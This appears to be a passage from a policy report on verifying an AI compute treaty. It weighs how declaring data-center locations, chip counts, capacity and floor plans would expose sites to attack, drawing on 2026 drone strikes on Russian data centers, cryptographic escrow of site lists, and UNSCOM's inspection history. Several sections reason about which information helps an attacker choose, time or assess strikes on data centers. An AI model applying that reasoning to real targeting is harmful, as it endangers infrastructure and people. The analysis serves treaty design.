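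The Sberbank building was unfinished when it was struck, so no records of past computations could have guided the attacker. Its expected importance, which was clear from the bank's published plans, made it a plausible target.

Any of the three states may also have used satellites, intercepted messages or informants. The attacks therefore show only that the attackers did not need verification data, which might still have helped them.

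### What outsiders can already see

Most data centers stand above ground and are hard to conceal. The Council on Foreign Relations says they have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet and that those built for frontier AI can be far larger. Data centers also can't be moved the way the United States moved B-1 bombers out of the United Kingdom in October, so an address that was correct last year is almost certainly correct now.

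Details of large sites appear in documents long before the sites open. On the day of the Sberbank strike, The Insider reported that the bank planned to install some 120,000 servers on 60,000 square meters and to finish in the first quarter of 2027. The bank had signed a memorandum about the project in December 2020 with the regional government and the electricity company Rosseti. Any site of that size needs a similar arrangement for power, which involves people outside the company and usually construction visible by satellite.

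Companies also advertise their sites because customers want to know where their data will be. Meduza used company websites to list the cities where Yandex's main competitors keep their data centers. Researchers combine such announcements with satellite images and building permits, as the research group Epoch AI does for its public database of the largest AI data centers.

Outsiders can estimate which organizations depend on a company. DIESL's researchers looked at the internet's public address records, which list the providers that handle an organization's email or direct traffic to its website. They found that only about 5% of Russian public-sector domains appeared to depend directly on Yandex, and that organizations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova also used its services. An attacker could use the same method to predict part of the disruption from a strike.

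Public information is still incomplete. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites figures from the brokerage BCS showing that Russia had 181 data centers in February, but that total doesn't show which of them matter. Journalists disagree even on how many data centers Yandex has, although it is one of Russia's best-known companies. Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a separate site. A treaty declaration would have to settle such questions, and would cover the smaller sites that are harder for outsiders to find. A site list would mainly add completeness and certainty to what is already public.

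Public information is difficult to withdraw. After the first strike, Yandex blurred all four of its cloud data centers on its own maps, according to UNITED24 Media's *Yandex Hides All Four Cloud Data Centers on Maps*. The blurring did not affect any copies of the earlier images that people had already saved.

### What stays hidden

An aerial photograph shows the shape of a building and the equipment in its yard, but not how the operator has divided the work between halls, where the guards are or which doors they watch. Those missing details seem to have mattered little in the drone strikes of 2026. They would matter to a saboteur, but the 2026 attacks provide almost no evidence of how much inside information a saboteur needs or how easy it is to get.

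Outsiders also have only a rough idea of what would be hard to replace. They knew that Yandex's supercomputers ran on A100s, American chips that Russia cannot easily buy, but they would not normally know how many spare chips, transformers or cooling units an operator keeps in storage. The six-month estimate for Yandex came from people in the industry after the strikes.

It also matters how full each site is. A company with six equal data centers that wants to survive the loss of any one can fill each to at most five-sixths of its capacity, or about 83%, so that the other five can take on all the work. If it loses two, the remaining four have to do the work of five full ones, and some services stop. An attacker that knew how full the sites were would know how many it had to hit and in which week the company had the least spare capacity. Yandex's sites surely differ in size, but its problems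 followed this pattern.

Newspapers had reported the national figure of 90% by November, but they generally don't report figures for individual sites. Compute accounting would produce those figures. A Verifier that checks nearly all of a site's chip-hours for secret training runs also learns how many of those hours the chips spent idle.

An attacker also wants to know whether the attack worked. In 2026 the victims disclosed some of this information. Amazon told its customers about the damage, and Yandex admitted that its cloud service was running in emergency mode. But a company can choose what to disclose. Sberbank said that everything was normal, and Ukraine had to judge from photographs and customer complaints whether that was true. A Verifier that received regular readings from a site would see when the chips stopped and when they came back. If those readings leaked during a war, they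 would help the attacker decide whether to strike again.

Governments have their own reasons to record some of this information. After the Yandex strikes, Russia's digital ministry approved advice on protecting data centers. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) describes the three categories of critical site in that advice. The top category, K1, covers sites whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. K2 sites support important regional or industrial systems, and K3 sites mainly matter to the company that owns them. The ministry needs a ranking like this to decide which sites should get a bunker. An attacker who obtained the list of K1 sites could use it to choose targets, and that list would have been created without any treaty.

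### Measuring what verification adds

To measure how much verification adds to a data center's exposure, an analyst has to name an attacker and work out what it could learn about a site without the agreement. The analyst then has to ask whether the verification data would change which site the attacker chooses, how it gets in or when it acts.

In the Yandex case, suppose an attacker can hit three of six sites and wants to destroy the two that hold supercomputers, but doesn't know which they are. If its drones get through, its chance of success is 20%. A treaty declaration that listed the chips at each site would raise this to 100%, so the added exposure would be 80 percentage points. But an attacker who had read Yandex's blog would already have had a 100% chance, so the declaration would have added no exposure.

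Public sources cover very large data centers so well that the gap between what a militant group and a great power initially know about them is smaller than one might expect. Both initially know little about the sites' spare capacity, layout and staff routines.

What outsiders can already learn about data centers can also change after a treaty is signed. Russia's digital ministry wants existing data centers to be less visible from the air and new strategic ones to be built underground or in bunkers. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, has suggested using old coal mines, according to Trapnell's *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans*. Satellites would reveal less about such sites, so a rival would want more declarations and inspections, and an attacker would learn more from each declaration than they would today.

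A declared list of addresses would have added very little to the danger for sites as visible as Yandex's were in early October, but a weekly record of how full each site was could have added a good deal.

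## Lists of declared sites

Nuclear operators already fill in forms much like the ones an AI agreement would need. One is the *Qualifying Nuclear Facilities with Limited Operation Design Information Questionnaire* (2026) from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, for sites with small amounts of nuclear material. It has spaces for the site's address, owner, operator and purpose, drawings of its fences, entrances and storage areas, maps of the perimeter and nearby roads, and a description of its basic physical protection. The form is marked highly confidential, and whoever receives it has to sign for it.

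The form would suit a data center if chips replaced nuclear material. Copying all of it would be a mistake, though, because some answers would help an attacker far more than they would help a Verifier.

### What each item would reveal

The location and owner of a big commercial data center are usually public, so declaring them reveals little. A tenant list would reveal more, since it could show that an intelligence agency rents space in an ordinary-looking building. The Verifier does not need a tenant list as long as some company or ministry is legally responsible for the site.

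Outsiders can estimate the number of chips at a site from its power supply. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, so a site with a 140-megawatt supply could run about 100,000 of them. The estimate is rough, because newer chips do more work per watt and a half-finished site may have power but no chips. An attacker could use a declared count of each type of chip to learn which of two similar buildings holds the equipment that is hardest to replace, but a Verifier needs that count more than any other declared item.

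A site's total power supply is a useful check on the number of chips declared there. If a state declared 50,000 H100s, which would use about 70 megawatts, at a site with a 140-megawatt supply, the Verifier would want to know what the other 70 megawatts were for. An attacker would learn very little from the total. It would learn much more from details of how electricity reaches the chips and what happens when the grid fails, but the Verifier doesn't need those details for this check.

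Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together, so a Verifier will want to know how much data can flow between sites. A figure for the capacity of the network links would be enough, while a map of the cable routes would also help a saboteur find the cables.

The floor plan is probably the most dangerous item, because it would greatly help a saboteur. But inspectors need some kind of plan to be sure they have seen every hall. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a workable solution in its safeguards, the system of declarations, inspections and monitoring for nuclear material. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state can ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, so the agency doesn't have to take a copy away.

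How much a site's declared use reveals depends on the wording. "Commercial cloud services" would describe most sites and so reveal nothing, but if one entry in a hundred reads "military", an attacker knows which site to target. A rule that only limits the number of chips doesn't need the list to include each site's use.

The shortest useful declaration would list the site's address, its responsible owner, the number of chips of each type and two capacity figures. For a large commercial site, only the chip numbers would add much to what a capable rival already knows.

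### Large, small and secret sites

The last column of the table gives the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimates of how easily outsiders could find data centers of different sizes. They come from the institute's commentary on its treaty proposal, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The power figures use the rule of thumb above, and the times assume, as before, that an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second.

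| H100s or equivalent | Power | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | Under 3 hours | Yes, it is hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| Under 100 | Under 140 kW | 4 months or more | Difficult |

The estimates are judgments, and better chips will make them too optimistic. A building that draws 14 megawatts may hold the equivalent of 10,000 H100s today and several times that with later hardware, while looking the same from space.

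If these figures are right, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a banned training run in under two weeks, so the draft treaty's list has to include sites of that size. But a rival may not already know about those sites. The list would therefore be most useful to an attacker for the same sites where it is most useful for verification.

Exposure matters less for ordinary small sites. A 1,000-chip site has a hundredth of the computing power of a 100,000-chip site, and few states would use a long-range missile on it. But a small, lightly guarded site might be more tempting to a militant group, or to a rival that had already destroyed the large sites and wanted to destroy the rest.

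Secret sites are different because declaring one, whatever its size, removes the secrecy that protects it. A state may have hidden a military cluster, or a reserve it hopes would survive a war, because it has no better way to protect the site. States will probably resist declaring such sites or leave them off the list.

The commentary also discusses staging the declarations by size. Parties might declare every site with more than 100,000 chips and place it under monitoring in the first ten days, then do the same for every site with more than 10,000 chips in the next 30 days. This would start with the entries that reveal least and give intelligence agencies time to look for the rest. The commentary acknowledges that it would also give a cheating party time to hide chips.

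### Moving the chips

The same proposal would consolidate chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to ship their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. To find those clusters, governments would go through sales records, interview technicians who build data centers, and require owners to report any cluster above 16 H100s. International inspectors would oversee the process.

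Consolidating chips into fewer sites makes inspection much easier, but it also gives an attacker fewer and more valuable targets. Suppose a country has a million chips, spread over five sites of 100,000, 30 sites of 10,000 and 200 sites of 1,000. An attacker who can destroy five sites would choose the five largest, which hold half of the country's chips. A list of all 235 sites would not increase the damage from this first strike, since the attacker could find the five largest without it. But if the country moved the chips from its 200 smallest sites into the five largest, each of the five would hold 140,000 chips, and the same attack would destroy 70% of the total instead of 50%.

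The country would have only 35 sites to defend instead of 235, which would partly make up for this. If about 99% of AI compute is already in large data centers, as Rodriguez and Cox say in their summary of *AI 2040*, there isn't much left to move. The effect would be greatest in countries whose chips are unusually scattered.

According to the treaty's commentary, some of this vulnerability is useful because centralizing the chips would make it easier for the other parties to destroy them if a state kept violating the treaty. This is unlikely to reassure a government deciding whether to sign.

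Chips that could report their location would make consolidation less necessary. Scher and Thiergart describe a design in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply shows roughly how far the chip is from that server. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds can be no more than 200 kilometers away. This could show that a chip was still in the right country without revealing which building it was in. The weak point is the secret key that each chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. The commentary estimates that developing adequate security for this kind of remote monitoring would take two to five years, and refitting existing chips perhaps another one or two.

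### What nuclear states have told each other

Baker and colleagues answer the worry about targeting by pointing out that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker had already made this point in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), adding that nearly all states have also agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. India and Pakistan also exchange lists of nuclear sites and have pledged not to attack them. The precedent is real, but it matters who received which information.

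| | START (1991) | New START (2010) | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who received the data** | The other parties | The other party | The agency |
| **What they received** | Numbers, types and locations of weapons, with coordinates and site diagrams | Similar data, plus the warheads on each deployed missile and an identifier for each launcher | The location, purpose and layout of each facility, and how it handles nuclear material |
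| **What the public could see** | Most of the original database, without coordinates or site diagrams | National totals, plus whatever each party chose to publish about its own forces, again without coordinates or diagrams | Very little |

START and New START limited long-range nuclear weapons. Under START, each side received diagrams of the other's whole missile bases, which showed the main roads between the maintenance facility and the groups of silos, according to the U.S. State Department's *Annex J to the MOU*. Each side also had to report any change in its declared data, and the location of the change, within five days, under the U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol*. If a data center agreement had the same rule, each side would learn within a week of every large delivery of chips to the other's data centers.

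The public received much less of this data than the treaty parties did. The *START Treaty* (U.S. State Department) let the parties publish the original database and its photographs, but they could release coordinates and site diagrams only if both sides agreed. Article VII of the *New START Treaty* kept that restriction and extended it to the identifiers of individual weapons. The United States at first released nothing. Podvig (2011), in *Where is the New START data*, called this disgraceful and doubted that the United States could justify classifying data it had already sent to Russia, but did not object to withholding the coordinates. One reader replied that anyone could find all the launch sites on Google Earth.

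That reply would apply equally to the largest data centers. For smaller ones, a rule that only the treaty partner may see the coordinates would help somewhat, because a militant group may have no other way to get them. The rule would not protect the sites from the partner itself, and it would protect them from others only until someone leaked the list.

Baker's comparison also omits a military difference between missiles and data centers. START required the Soviet Union to base its truck-mounted missiles in declared areas of no more than five square kilometers, with up to ten launchers in each. In a crisis, though, the launchers could disperse across a deployment area around those bases of up to 125,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Greece. The Americans knew where the missiles were based, but that would not have told them where to find one during a war. Both countries also had submarines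 at sea, which no list of bases could expose. Data centers can't disperse, so the chips would still be at their declared locations during an attack.

New START expired on February 5, 2026, and Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that nothing legally binding has replaced it. Russia had already stopped allowing inspections and sending notifications during the war in Ukraine, according to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* Both sides still have everything they received before then, because a state can stop sending updates but cannot take back a list it has already shared.

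The history of safeguards suggests that declarations also tend to grow. Baker notes that the early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments responded by demanding much more. Under the Additional Protocol, which many states have since accepted, a state must now declare items that include uranium mines, nuclear waste, fuel-cycle research, and the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol Handbook for Sites* includes a separate form for information about buildings.

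An AI agreement might grow in the same way, from data centers to chip factories and server assemblers. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding hidden data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and the data centers may be hard to detect. They are probably right, but the records would show a saboteur which suppliers each site depends on.

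### Committing to a list without revealing it

In 2018 the United States wanted North Korea to declare all of its nuclear sites. North Korea did not want to, because the list could be used to choose targets if the talks failed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit to a complete list at the start but reveal the entries one at a time as the talks progress.

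The method relies on a cryptographic commitment, a digital fingerprint that fixes a record now without revealing it. A hash function makes the fingerprint by turning a text of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits long. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string.

To make the commitment, the state divides its map into a grid. At a resolution of one minute of latitude and longitude, a rectangle around North Korea has 151,200 grid points. For each point, the state writes an entry that describes the site there or records that there is none. It then adds a long random number to the entry and hashes the result. Without the random number, a rival could hash a guess, such as "data center, 20,000 H100s", and see whether it matched. The entry also includes a random number chosen by the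 other side, which proves that the state did not prepare the commitment before receiving that number.

The state next joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process with the results. After 18 rounds, a single hash remains, which depends on every entry in the list. At first, the state hands over only this hash, which fits on a piece of paper and doesn't reveal how many sites there are.

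The two sides then need a way to select entries. Random selection gives the Verifier the most confidence, but Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself and begin with sites that are already known. To prevent either side from rigging a random draw, the parties could use a public source of random numbers, as UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests for a scheme in which a state would show satellites that randomly chosen missile silos were empty. (The last step would not work for data centers, because a satellite can't see whether a hall contains chips.)

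Drawing points from the grid would rarely turn up a site, since nearly all the points are empty. So the state would also have to commit to a numbered list of its sites, which would reveal how many it was declaring.

To open an entry, the state hands over the text, the random numbers and the 18 neighboring hashes on the path to the top. The Verifier recomputes the top hash and compares it with the one it received at the start. If they match, the state hasn't changed the entry since then. The Verifier learns nothing about the other sites in the process. An entry can also have several layers. Philippe and colleagues put the type of site and its coordinates in the first layer and the inventory in a second, which the state might not open until just before an inspection. A data center's floor plan could sit in a third layer that the state opens only if the first two raise questions.

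A matching hash shows that the state has not changed its declaration. Inspectors still have to visit the site and count what is there to check that the declaration is true.

The Verifier can also use the grid to check for missing sites. If it suspects a building, it names the coordinates, and the state has to open that point far enough to show whether the building is in the declaration. The state has to allow a special inspection if the building is missing from the list; otherwise the inspectors can wait until its turn comes. This gives the state a good reason to make the list complete. But every question confirms or refutes a guess, so a Verifier with unlimited questions could map the whole list, and the treaty would need to limit how many it can ask. The Verifier might not want to ask many anyway, because each question shows the state what the Verifier's spies have noticed.

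Data centers would also test the scheme because their inventories change all the time as they receive and retire chips. Philippe and colleagues assume a freeze in which North Korea agrees not to move weapons between sites. For changing inventories, they propose repeating the commitment at regular intervals and including the previous commitment in each new signature, so that a state cannot later rewrite its history.

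The mathematics is probably the safest part. To fake an entry, a state would have to find two texts with the same hash, which takes about 2^128 attempts by brute force for a 256-bit hash. Researchers have found such pairs for SHA-1, an older hash function, but only after years of warning. The parties could combine several functions, so that the commitment stays secure as long as one of them does. They could also make new commitments if doubts arose, but this would not help if someone learned to reverse the old hashes, which the other side would have kept. Nobody has reversed a hash function currently recommended by the US standards agency.

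More recently, researchers have tried to avoid opening entries at all. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data. A state could use the same tools to prove that the chip counts on its hidden list add up to less than an agreed cap. The proof would not show that the counts are accurate, so someone would still have to check at least some of the sites.

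### How much would sampling catch?

Suppose a state commits to a list of 100 data centers, and five of the entries are false, perhaps because they understate the number of chips. The Verifier opens ten at random and inspects those sites. It misses the cheating only if all five false entries are among the 90 it leaves closed, which has a probability of

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

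The chance of catching at least one false entry is therefore about 42%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of entries opened and the number that are false.

| Entries opened | Chance of detection, five false | Chance of detection, one false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 10% |
| 30 | 84% | 30% |
| 45 | 95% | 45% |

With five false entries, the Verifier has a fairly good chance of finding at least one while most of the list stays hidden. The last column is less encouraging, because a single false entry for a very large site could hide enough chips for a serious violation. All of these figures assume that entries are selected at random. A state that chose the order would leave the false entries until last, and the Verifier could open 95 entries without finding one.

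It would be better to treat large and small sites differently. Suppose 20 of the 100 sites are so large that every intelligence service knows where they are. The state could open all 20 without giving away their locations, and the inspectors would catch any false entry among them. If all five false entries were among the other 80, opening ten of those at random would give a 50% chance of catching at least one. Opening 30 at random from the full list would raise the chance to 84%, but would expose about 24 small sites instead of ten. The choice depends on how much the state fears for its small sites and how much harm the Verifier thinks those sites could do.

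Sampling cannot find a site that the state left off the list. If all 100 entries are true and the state has a 101st data center in a mine, the Verifier can open every entry and find nothing wrong. It has to learn about the mine from another source, such as a satellite, an informant or a gap in the chip sales records, before the coordinate test is useful.

Opening an entry cannot be undone. If the agreement collapsed after 30 of 100 entries had been opened, the other side would keep those 30 addresses and their chip counts. The remaining 70 would be as well hidden as before, which is the main advantage over handing over the full list on the first day. North Korea could have moved its warheads out of the sites it had revealed, but moving a large data center would mean building another one, probably in view of the same satellites.

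## Inspectors on site

Once a state has declared a data center, inspectors have to go there and count the chips, because satellites can't show how many of its halls contain servers or which chips the servers hold. Inspectors can find that out in a day or two, but they will also notice how the building is laid out, which equipment would be hard to replace and how the guards work.

Harack and colleagues think data centers should be fairly safe to inspect. Inspectors go to see the layout, the hardware and the connections between machines, and they would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive by walking through. This is much less reassuring about sabotage than about theft, because layout and connections are among the few things about a large site that a saboteur can't get from public sources.

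Information can leak from an inspection if an inspector reports to an intelligence service at home, or if the team's equipment collects more than the host agreed to. Iraq accused United Nations inspectors of spying through much of the 1990s, and the accusation was at least partly true.

### UNSCOM in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and said it would lift sanctions only if Iraq complied. The United Nations Special Commission, or UNSCOM, checked everything except the nuclear program, which the IAEA handled. According to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, Iraq had to declare what it had and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors judged necessary.

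Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying them, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. More than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years, according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner 1999). They did not understand how elaborate Iraq's system for hiding weapons was until 1995. UNSCOM then asked the United States for spying technology and got it on terms that shut out most UN members. In March 1998 it adopted an American eavesdropping system so secret that only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to it.

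The best-documented part of the story is a memo that Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who then ran UNSCOM, gave to the director of the CIA in September 1996. Ekeus wrote that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" since January but had been "denied access to the data", so it could not see the intelligence it was helping to gather. Gellman (1999) quoted the memo in *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* on January 6, 1999.

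That article and one in the Boston Globe set off the scandal. They described an operation code-named Shake the Tree, which used commercial scanners to pick up the radio traffic of the Iraqis who moved contraband out of the inspectors' way. The US government confirmed the operation the same month. It also admitted that it had received intelligence from the inspectors, but called this a by-product of their work, since the men who hid the weapons also guarded Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein. Officials denied having worked with UNSCOM to undermine his regime. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) pointed out that the wording did not rule out an operation that aimed at weapons but still produced information that Washington used for other purposes.

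The UN's position was unclear. Ekeus's successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, said that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody. Confidants of Kofi Annan, the secretary-general, told Gellman that Annan had convincing evidence that it had. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Annan's spokesman rejected what these "so-called confidants" had said.

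A more serious allegation followed on March 2. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the cameras sent pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999) reports that the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives, and that they hid antennas inside that could intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. UNSCOM's chairmen did not know. The messages had little to do with banned weapons, and one inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops.

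US officials told Gellman that they had weighed the risk of discrediting arms control and thought discovery very unlikely. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that they were American. Britain intercepted the agent's report and asked Washington for an explanation but did not get one.

This second operation remains an allegation, though a detailed one. Gellman relied on unnamed government employees and on documents describing a classified program. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether it had done so without telling UNSCOM. Ekeus did not believe the story, because the relays stood in the open and Iraqi agents took them apart all the time. Press accounts of the spying also disagreed. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that the New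 York Times had a single CIA officer installing an eavesdropping device, while Time had several military intelligence operatives planting bugs. Scott Ritter, a former inspector who had resigned in protest at US policy, went further, saying that as many as nine CIA officials had worked with UNSCOM while a coup against Saddam was being prepared, according to IPS's *POLITICS-UN* (1999).

Ekeus's objection matters for data centers. Iraq had the relay stations for years and could open them at any time. If Gellman's sources were right, Iraq still did not find the antennas, and a host should be wary of any device it did not build itself.

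### Did the inspections help choose targets?

On December 16, 1998, the day after Butler reported that Iraq was not fully cooperating, the United States and Britain began 70 hours of air strikes. They fired about 415 cruise missiles and flew 650 sorties, according to the Arms Control Association's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*. UNSCOM had withdrawn its staff just before the strikes.

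The main evidence that UNSCOM's work shaped the target list comes from William Arkin, a defense analyst who studied the list and consulted almost a dozen officers and analysts familiar with the planning. UNSCOM had put together a folder on each building it wanted to inspect. Arkin (1999), in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, wrote that these became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. WSWS (1998), a socialist news site that opposed the strikes, quoted a Los Angeles Times report that the Pentagon had a "pile of information" from UNSCOM.

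Inspectors could have made a difference for perhaps 30 of the 100 targets on the list. Another 34 were air defenses and six were airfields, which an air force can find for itself. Of the 30, 12 were weapons plants and research centers, and 18, including individual barracks, belonged to the organizations that both hid weapons and protected Saddam. UNSCOM had spent years studying places like these. Its cameras monitored the suspected missile plants, and Arkin says it had catalogued particular machines that Iraq could not replace. The general in command, Anthony Zinni, would approve only sites that planners had identified with a high degree of certainty, so such information could determine whether a building was on the list.

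The target list left out suspected chemical and biological production sites. Defense secretary William Cohen said this was to spare civilians, but Arkin says the planners could not identify the sites well enough to satisfy Zinni. If Arkin is right, Iraq had put its missile plants in greater danger by letting cameras into them than it would have by hiding them.

But Arkin did not publish the folders, and the Americans had other sources on Iraq, including satellites, spy planes, and Saddam's son-in-law, who had defected and revealed parts of the weapons programs. They had also bombed some of the palaces in 1991, before UNSCOM existed. The inspectors' information very likely helped the planners in 1998, but nobody outside the operation can say how many of the 30 sites they would have missed without it.

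The attack was costly for verification too. Iraq kept UN weapons inspectors out for almost four years afterwards.

### Why Iraq kept obstructing

The United States found no banned weapons when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, yet it kept blocking inspectors for two more years and faced sanctions and air strikes for it.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect its regime. The Special Security Organization, which hid the weapons, also guarded Saddam. His palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The United States was backing his domestic opponents, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to Saddam's security. On captured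 tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the refusals as a sign that Iraq still had weapons.

Other sources explain Iraq's obstruction differently. UNSCOM's January 1999 report says that Iraq never made a complete disclosure and acknowledged limiting its early disclosures to keep substantial banned weapons. A 2010 article in The Foreign Service Journal describes the obstruction as a bargaining tactic. Saddam gave up as little access as he could while trying to get the sanctions lifted, because delaying inspectors for an hour or two while Iraqis cleaned out a site risked only longer sanctions and limited strikes. Postwar investigators thought he wanted Iran to believe that he might still have weapons.

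These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Iraq's reasons probably changed. Iraq was hiding a biological weapons program until the defection in 1995, while Koblentz's argument is about the late 1990s. The pattern of blocked visits can't by itself show why Iraq blocked them, since the same organization handled both weapons and bodyguards. The tapes and the absence of weapons are better evidence, and they support Koblentz's argument about the later years. But nobody in UNSCOM had the tapes, and Iraq had already deceived its inspectors for four years, so they had little reason to accept a more innocent explanation.

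### Who should the inspectors work for?

In March 1999 a UN panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim proposed a new inspection body. The panel said the body's relationship with intelligence services "should be one-way only" (quoted by the Acronym Institute). Governments could pass tips to the inspectors but would get nothing back.

The result was UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission. UN employees staffed it and Iraqi oil exports funded it, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*. Its head, Hans Blix, required complete allegiance to the UN and wanted to end the practice of "borrowing" experts from governments, the Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food* reported. A British minister told the UK Parliament in 2002 that UNMOVIC did not have to tell Britain which Britons it hired.

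UNMOVIC's break with the past was incomplete. The Mail & Guardian reported that governments still provided about half the staff, and that Blix's team included 27 Americans, about a tenth of the total, along with 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons. A UN contract changes who pays inspectors, but it can't stop them from sharing information with people in their home countries. The one-way rule also has a gap. If a government suggests a building and later reads in a public report that inspectors went there and found nothing, it has learned something about the building. UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before the invasion, too short a time to show whether its rules worked.

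The United States and the Soviet Union had a simpler arrangement under the INF Treaty. Each side's inspectors openly worked for their own government, and the American inspectors came from an agency of the Defense Department. The Soviets assumed that anything these inspectors saw would reach Washington, and they planned each visit accordingly. Iraq's position was harder because it had to admit inspectors who were officially neutral without knowing which of them actually were.

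Either model could work for data centers. International staff would keep the rival's own officers out of the building but would let in citizens of many other countries. The people best qualified to recognize an AI server mostly work for a few chip and cloud companies with interests of their own. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement might start with third-party inspectors and gradually move to direct inspection by the other side. The inspectors' reports could go into cryptographic escrow to delay the other side's access, and the parties could shorten the delay as trust grew. A six-month delay would make a report useless for timing an attack but would not protect the floor plan, which would change little in that time.

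### Seven inspections or three

The same fear lay behind the 1963 dispute over whether a nuclear test ban should allow seven inspections a year or three. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The two sides also disagreed about how the visits would work, as Daley notes, so agreeing on a number between three and seven might not have produced a complete ban.

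A hypothetical example shows how much the four extra visits mattered. Suppose 50 tremors a year were unexplained, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose among them at random. With seven visits a year, inspectors would have a 55% chance of reaching at least one test site in the first year, compared with 28% for three visits. After three years, the chances would be 91% and 62%. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors. A Verifier that could wait would therefore lose less from having only three visits a year than the one-year figures suggest, though it would learn of a violation later. Each visit also gave inspectors another chance to spy on the host.

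### Managed access

Later treaties limited the number of visits and also set out what inspectors could do on each one. START's verification protocol is about 500 pages long, according to Harack and colleagues. The table gives the main kinds of limit, with examples from the INF Treaty, START and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's examples come from its rules for challenge inspections, in which one member accuses another and asks for a visit.

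| Limit | Example | What it costs in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | INF: 20 short-notice visits a year at first, then 15, then 10 | Inspectors may not reach a given site for years |
| Notice | INF: at least 16 hours before the team lands, but it names the site only after landing. Chemical weapons: 12 hours before landing, then up to 108 hours before it gets inside | The host has time to remove small objects |
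| Escorts | INF: the host's staff accompany the team and take any photographs | Inspectors can't wander off or talk privately with workers |
| Approved equipment | INF: measuring tools, scales, cameras and radiation detectors | The team misses anything its tools can't measure |
| Covers | START: the host may cover warheads if inspectors can still count them. Chemical weapons: the host may cover equipment and log off computers | A cover may hide a violation |
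| Other evidence | Chemical weapons: a host that refuses full access must try to answer the accusation in another way | The host has a say in what the team sees |

These limits work best when the banned object is large. INF inspectors could look only into spaces big enough to hold a banned missile or one of its stages, which kept nearly everything else on a base hidden and barely reduced the chance of detecting a violation. START inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm that an object under a cover was not a warhead, without learning what it was.

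Chemical weapons violations are harder for inspectors to detect because they can be small and easy to clean up. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether one would satisfy an accuser. Harack and colleagues also warn that a state could abuse challenge inspections by requesting access to a site for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

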